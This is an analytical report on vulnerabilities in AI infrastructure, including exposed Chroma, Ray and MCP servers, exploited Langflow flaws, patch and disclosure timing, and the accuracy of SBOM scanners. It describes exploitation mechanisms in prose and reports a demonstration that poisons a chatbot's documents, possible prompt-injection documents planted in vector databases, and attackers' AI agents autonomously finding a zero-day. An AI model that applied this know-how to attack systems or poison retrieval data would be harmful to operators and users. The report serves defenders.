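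TrendAI reports that 1,227 of the 1,467 MCP servers (84%) used SSE, an older method of sending messages that the protocol's maintainers now advise against. This is weak evidence of vulnerability, because the maintainers replaced SSE only in March 2025 and a server may keep offering it so that older applications can still connect.

The tools on these servers are more worrying. Seventy hosts offered one called "execute_sql", which runs database commands, and 39 offered a store of an agent's past conversations and working notes. Several gave access to medical records. An outsider can call such a tool directly, without going through a model or exploiting a flaw. However, some of the 70 databases may contain only test data, since a tool's name does not show what data it can access.

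### Open Chroma databases

In April 2025, UpGuard, a company that monitors its customers' suppliers, found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet. It requested a list of each database's collections (named groups of documents) and then their contents. It received data from 406 databases (35%), while the others returned a login error or were empty (UpGuard, 2025).

UpGuard concludes that about a third of the databases allow anonymous access. The true share may be higher, because empty databases with no login weren't counted as open. Far fewer exposed anything sensitive, since most of the 406 open databases were simple experiments. But some were clearly in use, including several with information on rental properties in and around India and one with customer support conversations.

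The most notable database contained personal data on designers who contribute to the design platform Canva. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* traces the leak to a very small Russian company using a server in Estonia. Canva had collected the data but did not run the database, so patching its own systems would not have stopped the leak.

Chroma does not require a login unless the operator turns one on, which its documentation recommends for public deployments. Without a login, outsiders may also be able to change the data. UpGuard built a demonstration in which an attacker replaces a chatbot's documents with ones that send customers to the attacker's website. Elasticsearch, an older search database, also left logins off by default until its developers reversed that choice after frequent leaks.

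TrendAI's researchers also sampled documents from exposed Chroma servers. They used a language model on an isolated computer to sort the documents by subject, then discarded the text. The model's output listed personal and corporate data, along with a few dozen documents that appeared to be prompt injection attacks. If these classifications were right, someone may already have planted instructions in databases that chatbots read. No person checked the results, and the researchers advise taking them with "a large pinch of salt". Orca Security investigated Chroma and two other vector databases, Weaviate and Milvus, and found credentials, medical records and biometric data.

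The number of exposed Chroma databases seems to be growing. UpGuard counted 1,170 and TrendAI counted 2,500. A later entry, *PT-2026-41683*, in the 2026 vulnerability listings of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, reports more than 4,500, based on the search engine FOFA. A growth rate can't be calculated from these counts, because TrendAI's covers more than three months and FOFA may search differently from Shodan.

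### A flaw that upgrading could not remove

A login would not have protected all of these databases. In 2026 HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI models, reported a flaw in Chroma that attackers can exploit before the login check (CVE-2026-45829). Tonglet (2026) explains in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* that the flaw combines two mistakes.

Chroma searches by meaning, which requires an embedding model to convert text into numbers. An application that creates a new collection can tell the server which model to download from Hugging Face and can turn on a setting called trust_remote_code, which allows Python code included with the model to run. Chroma's Python server wrongly accepts both choices from anyone and loads the model before it checks the login. An attacker can publish a malicious model and send a request that names it. The server downloads the model, runs the attacker's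 code and only then rejects the request. The operator sees what looks like a failed request, but by then the attacker can read the server's access keys and all the stored data.

HiddenLayer gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026) shows that NIST had not added its own assessment by the day after publication. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) describes the flaw the same way as HiddenLayer but gives it 9.3, only because OSV's rating includes a marker for a proof-of-concept exploit. Positive Technologies, however, states that attackers are already using the flaw.

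Tonglet reported the problem to Chroma on 17 February 2026 and sent more emails a week later. On 5 March Tonglet tried to reach the company through IT-ISAC, a group where technology firms share threat information. On 16 April Tonglet tried all the earlier channels again, as well as social media. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026), Chroma had still not responded when the flaw became public on 18 May, 90 days after the first report.

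Chroma's developers kept releasing new versions during those 90 days. Snyk's *chromadb* lists nine releases between 19 February and 5 May, all with the same two critical and three high-severity flaws. The last of them, version 1.5.9, was still the newest in October. GitLab's advisory database entry covers all versions from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 and reads "there is no solution available yet". Snyk nevertheless rated the project's maintenance as "sustainable", partly because it had a release in the past year. Operators who choose packages by such a rating can't tell from it whether the developers answer security reports.

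HiddenLayer's decision to publish gave attackers a description of a flaw that nobody had fixed. But after three months of silence, waiting longer offered little prospect of a fix, and operators could not protect themselves from a problem they had never heard of. Once they knew, they had several options:

| Action | Effect on CVE-2026-45829 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to 1.5.9 | None | The newest version is vulnerable too |
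| Require a login | None | The code runs before the login check |
| Return to a version before 1.0.0 | Removes the flaw | Leaves other flaws, and may break the application |
| Switch to Chroma's server written in Rust | Removes the flaw | The operator has to change the deployment |
| Allow connections only from trusted machines | Blocks outsiders | An attacker who controls a trusted machine can still get in |

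Tonglet recommends the last two. Going back to an old version is a poor choice because of a second flaw that lets an attacker run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) lists it in every version from 0.4.17 to 1.5.9, with no fixed version. The attacker needs a login and permission to change a collection, but a database that lets anonymous visitors change its contents probably gives anyone that access. Operators who had stayed on version 0.6.3 avoided the first flaw but still had the second.

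Using Shodan, Tonglet found that 73% of exposed Chroma servers ran version 1.0.0 or later. Positive Technologies presents this as the share "estimated to be affected", which is too high because, since version 1.0.0, Chroma's start command and container images have run the Rust server, which does not have the flaw. The true share could be far lower.

Version numbers cause the same problem inside companies. The software company Red Hat says in *CVE-2026-45832*, its entry for a related flaw, that its AI products include a vulnerable version of Chroma but do not run the Python server by default. A scanner that inventories packages could still flag every copy.

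### Assessing AI companies from outside

Black Kite assesses whole companies in a similar way. In November, it found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Outsiders can examine a company's websites, mail servers and remote-access gateways and often infer which products and versions they run. They normally cannot see the libraries inside a chatbot, the drivers on a training cluster or the model servers on a private network. Black Kite's *Mythos Is Hardening Enterprise Security. It's Also Softening Your Supply Chain* (2026) states that only 329 of the more than 1,240 high-priority CVEs its researchers examined, about a quarter, are detectable from public information.

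The 34.2% may therefore leave out many companies whose flaws are in the AI stack itself. Most of the flaws behind it are probably in web and network software that companies in other industries also run. It may also include false alarms, because a version number does not prove that a flaw is exploitable and an address can belong to a cloud provider or a previous tenant. If Black Kite counts any company with at least one critical flaw, the figure also depends on how much software each company runs, as Orca's 81.2% does.

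The figure would be more informative beside one for suppliers of similar size that do not sell AI, assessed in the same way. If a third of those also had a critical flaw, customers would have no special reason to distrust AI companies. Black Kite reports that, among suppliers in general, mid-market companies and smaller suppliers take an average of 197 days to detect a vulnerability and 60 days to fix it. For the largest companies it gives 14 and 21 days, but it describes these as times they "have reduced or will be able to reduce" to, which mixes results with expectations. Neither pair of numbers separates AI companies from others or can be converted into a share of suppliers with critical flaws.

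A customer can still use an outside assessment of a particular supplier. If it shows an old remote-access gateway, the customer can ask whether the supplier has fixed it and how long that took, details that the industry average doesn't include.

### Servers that scans miss or misjudge

Internet scans miss every server on a private network, which is where a well-run company keeps its model servers and databases. These servers may be just as outdated as the public ones, and an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop may be able to reach them. Scans can also miss servers on unusual ports and those that use the newer IPv6 system, which has too many addresses to search in full.

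Honeypots inflate the count of outdated servers. If one imitates Ollama, gives the expected answers to status queries and reports an old version, a scan will count it as a confirmed, outdated server. Sending a prompt would expose a crude decoy, but on a real server the prompt would use the owner's computing power without permission.

Some operators hide the version number, for example by putting another web server in front of the AI server to remove it from replies. If careful operators do this more often than careless ones, the servers with visible versions will be more outdated than the rest.

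A visible version number can also mislead. Linux distributions such as Debian often patch the old version of a program instead of moving to a new one, so that users get the fix without other changes. The patched program may report the same version number as before, and a scan will label it vulnerable. A Chroma operator who switches from the Python server to the Rust one can likewise remove the flaw without changing the version. A scan can also miss a vulnerable server, because an operator who upgraded vLLM but deliberately kept its old engine would have a server that reports a fixed version and still has the flaw.

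Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. TrendAI's researchers initially found a much larger share of Ollama servers in China, but the number fell suddenly early in 2025. They have no good explanation, but suggest that the operators may have closed the servers to the internet or switched to other software, or that Shodan may no longer have been able to observe them. In the last case, the servers would be as exposed as before to anyone who can still connect.

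## Attacks seen on unpatched AI software

An outdated server on the public internet shows only that an attack could work. Better evidence of actual attacks comes from decoy servers and from companies that investigate break-ins. Attacks on Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, are unusually well documented. Attackers had used at least 13 of its flaws by September 2026.

### Langflow's exploited flaws

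*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, written for VulnCheck by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists 12 of these flaws. Only one of the 12 was a known target before 2026. On 1 September, Arghire reported attacks on the thirteenth, CVE-2026-0768. The table covers four of the 13. A date with "by" is the day VulnCheck added the flaw to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so the attacks may have begun earlier.

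| Flaw | CVSS score | Public | Fixed version | First known attack | Added to CISA's KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | 7 April 2025 | 1.3.0 (31 March 2025) | By 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 9.4 | December 2025 | Later than 1.6.9 | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | 17 March 2026 | 1.9.0 (14 April 2026) | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
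| CVE-2026-5027 | 8.8 | March 2026 | Later than 1.6.9 | 20 May 2026 | Not listed by 27 August 2026 |

Langflow's developers fixed the oldest flaw in version 1.3.0, released a week before the flaw was published. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives the flaw's publication date as 7 April 2025. For CVE-2026-33017, the maintainers published their advisory on 17 March 2026, before releasing a fixed stable version. The NVD lists every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report on another Langflow flaw, dates version 1.9.0 to 14 April. If these dates are correct, operators who install only stable releases had no fixed version for four weeks, and attacks began on the second day of that period.

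Counts of Langflow flaws in "the KEV catalogue" differ, partly because VulnCheck and CISA each have one. In August 2026, VulnCheck's catalogue had 12. CISA's had six, according to both VulnCheck and CrowdSec. CISA's count also changed quickly, rising from three at the end of June to six on 4 August. CISA added one flaw on the same day as VulnCheck, but added another, CVE-2026-0770, 157 days after VulnCheck did.

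### How a public address came to run strangers' code

In Langflow, people build an agent by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box is a step, such as a call to a model or a database search, and can contain Python code. The result is called a flow, and its owner can make it public so that visitors can chat with the agent without an account.

When a visitor opens a public flow, the browser sends the server a request to prepare it. The request has to work without a login, because visitors don't have one. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that the server also accepted a description of the flow in the request. A stranger could send a flow with their own Python code in one of the boxes, and the server would run it without a sandbox. A safer design would still work without a login but would prepare only the flow that the owner had saved.

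The other three flaws in the table had different causes. CVE-2025-3248 was in a function that checks a user's code for mistakes. The function required no login, and checking the code could run parts of it. CVE-2025-34291 let a malicious page in a logged-in user's browser act as that user, because Langflow accepted requests from other websites. CVE-2026-5027 let an attacker choose where the server stored an uploaded file, including places from which the server would later run it.

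### Why the flaws recur

Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking AI Orchestration* describes a weakness in how Langflow uses its login code, though the researchers found nothing wrong with the code itself. Each address on the server has to declare that it requires a login, so a developer who forgets the declaration leaves that address open. The researchers listed the open addresses and examined them one by one, and attackers can do the same. If every address required a login unless a developer exempted it, a forgotten exemption would lock users out, and someone would soon report the mistake.

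That change would not have prevented CVE-2026-33017, where the developers left the address open on purpose. Langflow is difficult to secure mainly because it is designed to run users' code. In an online shop, a missing permission check might reveal another customer's order, but in Langflow it can let an attacker take control of the whole server. The Langflow developer who wanted administrators to bear the risk of code execution was right that the function is dangerous, but administrators can't restrict it if the software lets strangers in.

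Repairs have also been incomplete. CrowdSec reports that Langflow's developers fixed a flaw in the address that delivers profile pictures in version 1.7.1, then had to strengthen the same address again in 1.9.0. In October 2026 IBM, which owns Langflow, published four more flaws, so even operators who had upgraded after every earlier advisory had to upgrade again. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Langflow* that two of the flaws have a severity score of 9.8, can be exploited without an account, and affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and that IBM offers no workaround other than upgrading to 1.13.0. A third flaw lets a user with few permissions induce Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit code containing operating-system commands.

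The number of known flaws has grown partly because the software is getting more attention, as happened with TensorFlow and OpenClaw. Attention explains the attacks less well, because attackers return to software that gives them something of value.

### What the attackers did

Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks on cloud systems, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys with several cloud providers within hours of the March advisory. In the 48 hours after the advisory, the decoys recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four of them sent the same short test command and had the server report the result to an outside address, a way for an attacker to confirm that a server is vulnerable. Sysdig believes one person was probably behind all four.

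The other two addresses went further, listing files, looking for configuration files and databases, and trying to download a second program. One copied the server's environment variables, which on a typical Langflow server include database passwords and access keys for cloud accounts and model providers. Both sent data to the same outside server, so they may also have belonged to one person. The six addresses could therefore belong to only two attackers.

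Reiter and colleagues observed intruders for longer. One of their decoys ran Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login turned on. They started it on 12 May 2026, and less than eight days later an attacker had exploited CVE-2026-5027 and was typing commands on it. The attacker installed a remote-control program and a tool that searches for credentials. On 30 May the tool ran for about 20 seconds and sent its results to an outside server.

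Another attacker entered a decoy on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a Langflow flaw, more than a year after the fix, and began using the machine's computing power to mine cryptocurrency on 29 May. The attacker turned off the system's activity log on 10 June, used another Langflow flaw to install more software two weeks later, and then searched for further targets from the decoy. If the decoy had been a company's server, an upgrade at the end of April would have fixed the first flaw too late to keep the attacker out.

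The profile-picture flaw that CrowdSec describes lets anyone read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who has already stolen the key can produce a valid token, so an operator who upgrades without replacing the key may still be exposed to that attacker. CrowdSec advises operators to upgrade and replace the key.

### Ray and a disputed flaw

Attackers have done more against Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, even though it had no conventional unpatched flaw. Its developer, Anyscale, designed it to accept jobs without a login. A job is a program, so anyone who can connect to a group of Ray machines, called a cluster, can run code on it. Researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, and it was listed as CVE-2023-48022 with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale disputed the entry, arguing that running code is Ray's purpose and that operators should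 keep clusters on a private network.

Because of the dispute, many scanners did not report the flaw. Scanners that compare version numbers had no fixed version to compare with, and some scanners left out the flaw because databases labelled it as disputed. In March 2024 Oligo Security, the company that later traced the copied messaging code in model servers, reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters since at least September 2023. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and collected database passwords, cloud credentials and access keys for services such as OpenAI and Stripe. Throughout the campaign, which Oligo named ShadowRay, a victim's vulnerability scans could have come back clean.

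In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used captured clusters to find and infect others. The attackers limited how much of each machine their mining programs used, presumably so that owners would not notice. They distributed their code through GitLab and moved to GitHub after GitLab removed it. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, whether or not they had been compromised, compared with a few thousand at the time of its first report.

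Anyscale's position is reasonable for a cluster on a private network, where a login would mostly inconvenience users. But many operators evidently did not keep their clusters private. Ray's developers added a login in version 2.52, in late 2025, but left it off by default. A login that was on by default would probably have prevented more attacks than the warning in the documentation did.

### How quickly attacks begin

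Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit CVE-2026-33017 just under 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit was public on GitHub at the time, but the advisory gave attackers enough information to write one by naming the vulnerable address and describing the mistake. Theft of credentials began about five hours after the first attempt. Someone may have attacked a real server sooner, because Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory and they covered a tiny part of the internet.

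Some reports give shorter times, but these do not always measure the same event. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) has a heading about "exploitation in under four hours" for PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents. The text below it reports only that attackers scanned PraisonAI 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw became public. Scanning finds possible targets, and CISA does not count it as exploitation.

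Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 CVEs and shows the median time from disclosure to exploitation falling from 771 days for 2018 flaws to hours for 2024 flaws. Attackers have clearly become faster, but part of the fall arises because newer flaws have had less time to be exploited. When Sysdig wrote, a 2024 flaw had been public for at most a little over two years, compared with about eight for one from 2018. Any 2024 flaws that attackers first exploit in 2028 will raise the 2024 median. Langflow already has a late case from 2024, CVE-2024-37014, which VulnCheck added to its catalogue in August 2026.

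Black Kite cites a Mandiant figure that puts exploitation, on average, seven days before disclosure. A few zero-days exploited long before disclosure can pull the average below zero even if attackers exploit most flaws only afterward. Suppose attackers exploit eight flaws five days after disclosure and two flaws 55 days before. The average is (8 × 5 − 2 × 55) / 10 = −7 days, but an operator who installed every fix within four days would have been safe from eight of the ten. To judge how much patching faster would help, an operator needs to know the share of flaws exploited before disclosure and the typical delay between disclosure and exploitation for the rest.

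Sysdig gives the median time for organisations to deploy a patch as about 20 days, and Verizon's figure for flaws in the KEV catalogue is 43 days. Both are too slow to beat the first attackers. Sysdig, which sells products that detect attacks on running systems, concludes that such detection should become "the primary line of defense". The decoys support a less drastic conclusion, because many attacks, including those on CVE-2025-3248, came long after the first one. A patch that is three weeks late therefore still blocks many attacks. Posts that Intruder collected in November 2026 describe further attacks on the same flaw, 19 months after it became public, by someone looking for keys to AI services.

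Verizon's 2026 study found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% in the previous edition. The figure covers all kinds of software, and AI products probably account for a small part of it. It also includes zero-days, so patching alone could have prevented fewer than 31% of the breaches.

### Turning patches into attacks

A patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. The attacker compares the old code with the new and looks for changes that matter to security, such as an added check. The attacker then works out which input the check rejects and sends it to a server that still runs the old code. Security specialists have done this by hand for decades. It takes skill and patience, particularly when the developers have mixed the fix with unrelated changes, so operators had some time to upgrade.

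AI tools reduce that time, and Google's threat researchers reported in November 2026 that attackers already use them for this. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups are adopting frameworks in which several AI agents carry out the stages of an attack. According to Google, such a framework turned flaws into working attacks by itself in at least one case.

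Under a disclosure embargo, everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date, so that developers can write a fix and Linux distributions can prepare their packages. But open-source developers usually write the fix in a public repository. A person skimming the list of changes can miss an unlabelled fix, but a program can read the code of every change in thousands of projects. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that agents can use these public changes to build working exploits before the embargo ends. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

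A recent case outside AI shows that attacks do occur during embargoes. Moses, who heads information security at Amazon Integrated Security, reports that Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaws became public. It came through an anonymisation service. The attempt does not confirm Madhavapeddy's explanation, because the person responsible could have learned of the flaws from a leak or discovered them independently.

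The argument against embargoes is strongest for projects that publish a fix before they release it, as some in Hasan and colleagues' Java study did. Developers can keep an embargo useful by preparing the fix in a private copy of the code and publishing it on the day of the release. Abandoning embargoes altogether would help attackers more than operators, who would learn of flaws before they had a fix to install. The Langflow advisory of March 2026 came close to that situation, and attackers did not need to study the patch.

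Faster releases also put pressure on operators to install fixes sooner. A team that tests each upgrade for a month gains little when developers release a fix in two days instead of ten. Some teams with public servers will have to install security fixes before checking the quality of the model's answers, or take the servers offline until they finish testing.

### A zero-day in MONAI Label

Fast patching does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. On 10 September 2026, Amazon found an attacker's server open to the internet. The server ran Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents test the security of computer systems, and still held records of a campaign against universities in East Asia. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the operator supplied the targets' addresses and a goal, "obtain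 shell access", meaning the ability to enter commands on a machine. The agents chose the individual steps.

Most of the campaign failed. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the agents took 148 steps over about 16 hours in an unsuccessful attack on one university's database. According to Greig, those steps included an attempt to use Log4Shell. The agents also tried more than 30,000 combinations of user names and passwords on another server, again without success.

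The third target ran an open-source application for labelling medical images with AI. The agents mapped its functions and found that the one for uploading files let the sender choose where on the server a file went. About 11 minutes after they started mapping, they were writing files to the server. They gained full control only in a later session, by placing a file that Python runs when it starts and then launching a training job (Reed 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 013*). The attacker used the same flaw to break into a second university.

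Amazon did not name the application, but it was almost certainly MONAI Label. Its maintainers published an advisory for a matching flaw (CVE-2026-133968) on 18 November and credited Amazon's cloud division with the report. They released the fix, version 0.8.6, on 22 November, 75 days after the campaign began. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because its researchers found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China, based on the language of the prompts, the clock settings and the choice of targets.

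Some precautions could have protected the two universities in September, even though no upgrade would have. MONAI Label does not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server could try the attack. The maintainers now advise operators to turn the login on, keep the server away from untrusted networks and run it without administrator rights. The first two measures would have kept out an attacker without a password or access to the internal network. The third would have limited what the attacker could do with the files.

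Some attackers don't need a software flaw. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign that didn't rely on any single CVE. Its AI agents looked for wrong settings, exposed administration pages and weak passwords, and used whatever they found.

### What decoys and catalogues miss

Decoys attract attackers who search the whole internet for a particular product. They are much less likely to record someone who is targeting one company, or who already has an employee's password and attacks a model server on a private network. The results also depend on how researchers configure the decoy. VulnCheck, for example, enabled automatic login, which can let strangers exploit a flaw that normally requires an account. Decoys also can't show what an intruder who steals fake credentials would have done with real ones.

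Decoys sometimes also reveal attacks on other systems. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's sensors received requests from AI agents running on Artex, another open-source attack framework. Moses reports that the requests included the agents' working memory from attacks elsewhere. Investigators could therefore learn about campaigns that had never reached a decoy, but only because the attackers' tools leaked the information.

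CISA's catalogue misses other attacks. Disputed flaws such as Ray's don't fit its listing criteria well. CISA can also take months to list a flaw after evidence of exploitation appears. It had not listed CVE-2026-5027 by 27 August 2026, more than three months after an attacker used it on VulnCheck's decoy. The profile-picture flaw was also missing, although CrowdSec recorded attempts to exploit it from 275 addresses between 19 and 31 August. CISA's records can also be inconsistent. Reed notes that CISA's assessment of the MONAI Label flaw gave exploitation as "none", while its catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, with a three-day deadline for federal agencies to fix it.

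An entry in the KEV catalogue also doesn't show how often attackers use a flaw, so one that a single attacker used on two universities counts the same as one that criminals use every day. An entry is a good reason for an operator to act quickly, but the lack of one is poor evidence of safety.

### AI software compared with other targets

Counts of attacks on AI software can be much higher than the number of vulnerable servers. Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts on their Langflow decoys through three flaws, but they see only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet. A decoy stays vulnerable on purpose, and one automated program can attack it thousands of times. Sysdig infers "a large number of exposed instances" from Langflow's 145,000 stars on GitHub, but most of the people who starred it have probably never put a server online.

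Attackers can still gain more from older targets than from AI software. Moses describes one Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to break into over 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. That single campaign reached about as many devices as there are vulnerable Langflow servers in VulnCheck's data. CrowdSec classes the attacks on the profile-picture flaw, which came from 275 addresses, as "limited exploitation". Langflow's six entries in CISA's catalogue make up less than half a percent of the total, which was already nearly 1,500 at the end of 2025.

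The share is growing, although the label "AI infrastructure" can exaggerate it. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers a September batch of entries that includes LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette. LiteLLM passes requests from applications to different models, so it clearly belongs to the AI stack. Kestra schedules automated work of many kinds. Starlette is a general framework for Python web services, and an attacker who exploits it may be targeting an AI server or an ordinary website. The same batch included a flaw in SonicWall's products, which attackers have targeted for much longer.

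A captured AI server can still be valuable to attackers because it may have expensive GPUs and often stores keys to model providers, cloud accounts and company databases in one place. The intruders on the Langflow decoys and the attackers in the ShadowRay campaign went after these resources.

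## Why AI systems are hard to monitor

A company's security team first has to find its AI systems and work out which parts have known flaws. It then has to distinguish attacks from the many odd-looking things that agents do in their normal work. Researchers who recorded attacks on Langflow decoys had an easier task. They had built the machines, so they knew what was running and could treat every visitor as suspicious.

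### Finding the systems

Cloud scanners usually take regular snapshots of a company's accounts, so they can miss jobs that start and end between snapshots. If a scanner takes one snapshot a day and a training job runs once for six hours, the scanner has a one in four chance of detecting it. A security team can scan the job's container image instead, since the image still exists after the job ends. This works less well for notebooks, because a data scientist can install another package during a session. That package is not in the image, and the record of it may disappear when the session ends.

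Many companies also use several types of AI service at once. Orca Security found that 55.3% of AI cloud users had four or more of the 18 types it tracks, 19.6% had seven or more, and almost a fifth had only one. A company could probably use four types within Amazon's cloud alone, but each type has its own permissions, default settings and logs. Orca also reports that organisations whose models search their documents run an average of 3.78 different vector databases. Its list of these includes FAISS, a library that works inside another program, so a team that looked only for database servers would miss it.

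Employees install some AI tools without asking anyone. Orca cites a 2025 IBM study in which 20% of organisations that suffered a breach attributed it at least partly to such tools. Other software gets installed without even the user knowing. Someone exploited a flaw in the development process of Cline, a coding assistant, to publish an unauthorised version that also installed the OpenClaw agent. According to Orca, this affected about 4,000 developer machines in eight hours. A company that had approved Cline would have had no particular reason to look for OpenClaw.

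A company's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has found all its AI systems. In a survey on AI agents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into their agents, but 82% had discovered agents they did not know about. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents.

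### Listing the components

A team needs a list of a system's components to find known flaws in it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable version of this list. A generator reads the project's files and writes the SBOM, and a scanner checks it against a vulnerability database.

The quality of a software bill of materials (SBOM) depends heavily on which files the generator can read. A project file names the direct dependencies and often accepts a range of versions. A lock file records the exact version the package manager chose for every package, including transitive dependencies. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) looked for lock files in 2,414 open-source projects and tried to create the missing ones automatically.

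| Language | Projects | Already had a lock file | Researchers could create one | Total with a lock file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 1,033 | 481 | 532 | 98% |
| Ruby | 757 | 159 | 456 | 81% |
| PHP | 381 | 78 | 165 | 64% |
| Python | 243 | 23 | 42 | 27% |

Syft and Trivy, two popular tools for listing software components, produced identical lists from every lock file. Zhou and colleagues call the lists fully accurate, but they checked them against the same lock files, so the test shows only that the tools copy a lock file correctly. It doesn't show whether the file matches what is on a machine. Python did worst, partly because the researchers used only one Python package manager, Poetry. They expect other tools to work for the remaining projects. The Python result matters for AI because so much AI software is written in that language.

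SBOM generators do much worse on Python without lock files. Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, ran five generators on 1,000 packages from PyPI and scanned the resulting SBOMs with Grype. For comparison, they installed each package and checked what had been installed.

| Generator | Average share of alerts that were correct | Average share of real flaws found | False alarms |
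|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 17% | 21% | 978 |
| ORT | 16% | 20% | 449 |
| Syft | 12% | 16% | 926 |
| Trivy | 12% | 14% | 893 |
| GH-sbom | 6% | 8% | 2,793 |
| PIP-sbom (the researchers' own) | 81% | 80% | 47 |

On average, about 75% of the dependencies in the SBOMs were not installed. The generators had picked them up from files that the installer ignores. The evidence for missed flaws is weaker. The study counts only five for cdxgen, which is inconsistent with cdxgen finding just 21% of the real ones. PIP-sbom also had an advantage because it chooses packages by the same rules as the installer that produced the reference list.

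### Libraries inside other packages

Even a perfect list of a system's Python packages leaves out some of its software. Many packages need libraries written in languages such as C, and developers often copy these libraries into the package so that the package works on any Linux system. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found such copies in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages, but so many other packages depend on those packages that the copies affect 28% of PyPI.

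For example, the network analysis package igraph contains its own copy of libxml2, which reads XML files. If libxml2 has a flaw, an operator can install Debian's fix and still have the flawed copy inside igraph. A scanner that compares only package names and versions detects only igraph and raises no alert.

Scanners that do look inside packages tend to make the opposite mistake of reporting flaws that have already been fixed. A package may contain a copy of a component from a Linux distribution that had patched it but kept the old version number. Alexopoulos and colleagues found 241 packages with a copy of a component of OpenSSL, software that encrypts network traffic. Based on version numbers, 179 of them had a particular 2023 flaw, but only 102 did after accounting for the distributions' fixes.

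They also tested four existing tools on 217 copied libraries. At most a third of the flaws each tool reported applied to the copy it was checking. The researchers' own tool, PyXSieve, identifies exactly where a copy came from and raised no false alarms. However, the correct answers used for scoring came from PyXSieve's own matching method for most of the libraries, so its score is less reliable than the other four.

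The researchers used PyXSieve to look for ten selected flaws in the latest versions of popular packages. They found 39 packages that contained a copy of a vulnerable library and could run the flawed code. Together, these packages had more than 47 million monthly downloads. The maintainers have fixed 26 of them. Before those fixes, upgrading to the newest release would not have protected users of any of the 39, even though fixed versions of the copied libraries existed.

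### Scanners that disagree

Container images add the operating system's packages to the list. For *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven scanning tools on 48 images from the public library Docker Hub. Each tool's total fell between 191 and 18,680 vulnerabilities. Trivy and Grype agreed most, sharing 69% of their combined findings. No group of five tools agreed on more than 3.4% of theirs. Docker Hub listed eight of the images as having no vulnerabilities, but every tool found some among those eight.

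The disagreement came mainly from the databases. Tools that used similar databases produced similar results, but giving tools the same SBOM or comparing only one type of vulnerability ID made little difference. A company that changes scanners could therefore see the number of reported flaws rise or fall sharply even if its software hasn't changed.

Trivy's and Grype's results were much closer in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used lock files and no operating-system packages. The two scanners reported almost the same number of flaws in Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The gap was again largest for Python, where Grype reported 148 flaws and Trivy reported 109.

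Agreement between scanners does not make an alert useful. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 projects by hand and confirmed only nine. In the four Python projects, they confirmed four of 28, all in the music manager beets. They classed the rest as false positives, mostly because the project never used the flawed function, although the scanners had usually detected an old version correctly.

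A scan can also miss a flaw because the NVD does not list the products it affects or, as with Ray, because databases label it as disputed. A clean scan can therefore mean that the software is sound, or that the SBOM or the database is incomplete.

### Model files

Most software bills of materials (SBOMs) list packages but not the models those packages load. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that current SBOM standards do not adequately cover where training data came from, how a model was configured, or how it changed through repeated training and deployment. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds these details. Orca writes that most organisations keep better inventories of their Python packages than of their model weights, but gives no figure.

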